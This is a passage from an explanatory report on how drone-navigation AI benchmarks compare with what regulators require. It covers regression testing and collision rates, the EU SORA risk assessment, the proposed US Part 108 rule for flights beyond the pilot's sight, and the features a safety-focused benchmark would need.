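The most practical use of a benchmark score may be to compare versions of a system. Park and colleagues showed each model its last five camera views as well as the current one. The fine-tuned model's success rate rose from 31.2% to 43.8%, but Gemini's fell from 64.4% to 48.8%. On moving targets, Qwen3.5-27B went from a 26.2% success rate to no successes in 40 flights. A developer who retrains a model or changes its instructions could run the same episodes again and find a large regression within days. Small regressions are harder to find. To reliably detect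 a fall from 90% to 89%, testers would need about 15,000 independent flights of each version, though flying both versions on the same episodes could reduce that number.

A benchmark can justify rejecting a system, too. In 1,000 flights with a 6.0% collision rate, the 95% interval is roughly 5% to 8%, which rules out the claim that the system rarely collides under those test conditions. The developer would have to improve it or add a monitor that stops the collisions. A middling success rate is weaker grounds for rejection, as the fine-tuned model's real flights show.

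### What drone regulators ask for

Regulators do not approve drones on benchmark scores either. They start from the planned operation and ask who could be hurt.

In Europe, many operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which was developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA accepts it for its "specific" category, which covers operations too risky for the simplest rules but not risky enough to need full certification. An operator works through these steps:

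1. Describe the operation, including the drone, the area and the emergency procedures.
2. Find the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures such as a parachute can lower it.
3. Find the air risk class, from a to d, according to how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft.
4. Combine the two into an assurance level from I to VI.
5. Meet a list of safety objectives on matters such as maintenance, crew training and recovery from failures, with stronger evidence at higher levels.
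6. Show that the drone is unlikely to leave its planned area and endanger people nearby.

Under version 2.5, a drone up to one metre across that flies over a suburb of 2,000 people per square kilometre starts in ground risk class 5. If crewed aircraft seldom use the airspace, the operation is at level IV. A parachute that lowers the ground risk by one class brings the operation down to level III. Level III corresponds roughly to losing control of the operation no more than once in 1,000 flight hours, and level IV to no more than once in 10,000. Showing these rates by testing would take about 3,000 and 30,000 hours, respectively, without a failure. An airliner's systems need far more testing than this, but even 3,000 hours is far more than any of the benchmarks provides.

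The kind of evidence also depends on the level. For some objectives at low levels, the operator's own declaration is enough. At higher levels, the operator needs supporting evidence such as test results, and at still higher levels an independent party has to check it. A developer could perhaps submit benchmark flights as part of the evidence for one objective, but no objective requires the operator to show how often the drone finds a white car.

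Under the United States' Part 107 rules, type certification procedures do not apply to a small drone unless it flies over people under one particular provision, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2025). The rules instead limit how the drone is flown. Most commercial drones have to stay within sight of the pilot or a chain of observers, and CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that flying farther requires an individual waiver.

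The FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, Part 108, in August 2025. In July 2026 it sent the final version to the White House for review without making the contents public (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The details below therefore come from the proposal and may have changed.

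Mondaq's *FAA proposes new rule to normalize beyond visual line of sight operations* describes a proposal that would let drones fly beyond the pilot's sight at up to 400 feet without a waiver. A manufacturer's declaration that a drone meets industry standards accepted by the FAA would replace the traditional airworthiness certificate. Operators would still need FAA approval for where they fly, how many flights they expect each day, and where they take off and land.

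DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that drone operators would need either a permit or a certificate. Permits would cover lower-risk work, such as delivering parcels with drones of up to 55 pounds, and would limit fleet size and the population density of the areas below. Certificates would allow larger fleets and flights over more densely populated areas, but holders would need a safety management system (an organised way of finding and correcting hazards), a training programme, and assessments of communications risks and risks to people on the ground.

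According to Commercial UAV News' *FAA releases long awaited BVLOS NPRM Part 108*, every drone would also need to detect and avoid other aircraft. None of the benchmarks described earlier tests this ability, and the requirement is among the less settled parts of the proposal. Under some conditions, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. Ryan reports that the FAA asked for more comments on this in January 2026, and that congressional auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

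The FAA drew on flight experience for the rule. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports that participants in one FAA programme made more than 70,000 flights, over 48,000 of them beyond the pilot's sight. By comparison, DroneCATS has 100 real flights with one drone. Even 48,000 flights without an accident would show only that the accident rate is below about one in 16,000 flights, and the report does not give the number of accidents.

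### Features that a safety benchmark would need

A benchmark could supply better evidence if its designers counted harm the way regulators do. Existing benchmarks have some of the necessary features, but none has them all.

| Feature | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| Collisions reported separately from success | KinoUAV |
| Dangerous events per flight hour, sorted by severity | None of the four benchmarks |
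| Repeated flights with the variation reported | DroneCATS |
| Places kept out of training | KinoUAV and UAV-Track VLA |
| Realistic delays | DroneCATS in its main simulator and in real flight; UAV-Flow++ compensates for measured delay |
| Degraded sensing | Partly in KinoUAV |
| Wind and moving obstacles | Planned for KinoUAV |
| Equipment failures, conflicting air traffic and radio calls | Apparently none of the four |
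| Scored flights on a real drone | DroneCATS |

KinoUAV's test of degraded sensing is a good model for others because it reports collisions as well as successes. Yang and colleagues added random errors to the system's estimates of free space ahead and below. At the highest error level, the success rate fell only from 89.3% to 83.3%, but the collision rate rose from 6.0% to 10.7%. The success rate alone would have made the system look fairly robust.

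The score should also distinguish safe failures from dangerous ones. In KinoUAV's main test, at least 4.7% of flights neither reached the target nor hit anything. Some of those drones may have been hovering harmlessly, and others may have been flying away from the test area. A system should gain points if it detects that it is lost and lands or hands control to a person, and lose points if it reports arrival 39 times in the wrong place. If the design includes a monitor, the benchmark should record how often it steps in and whether the aircraft recovers.

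A simulator could run the 3,000 hours that correspond to SORA level III in about 124,000 flights of KinoUAV's typical length. The developer would also need enough real flights to show that collisions and near misses, counted in the same way, happen about as often to the simulated drone as to the real one.
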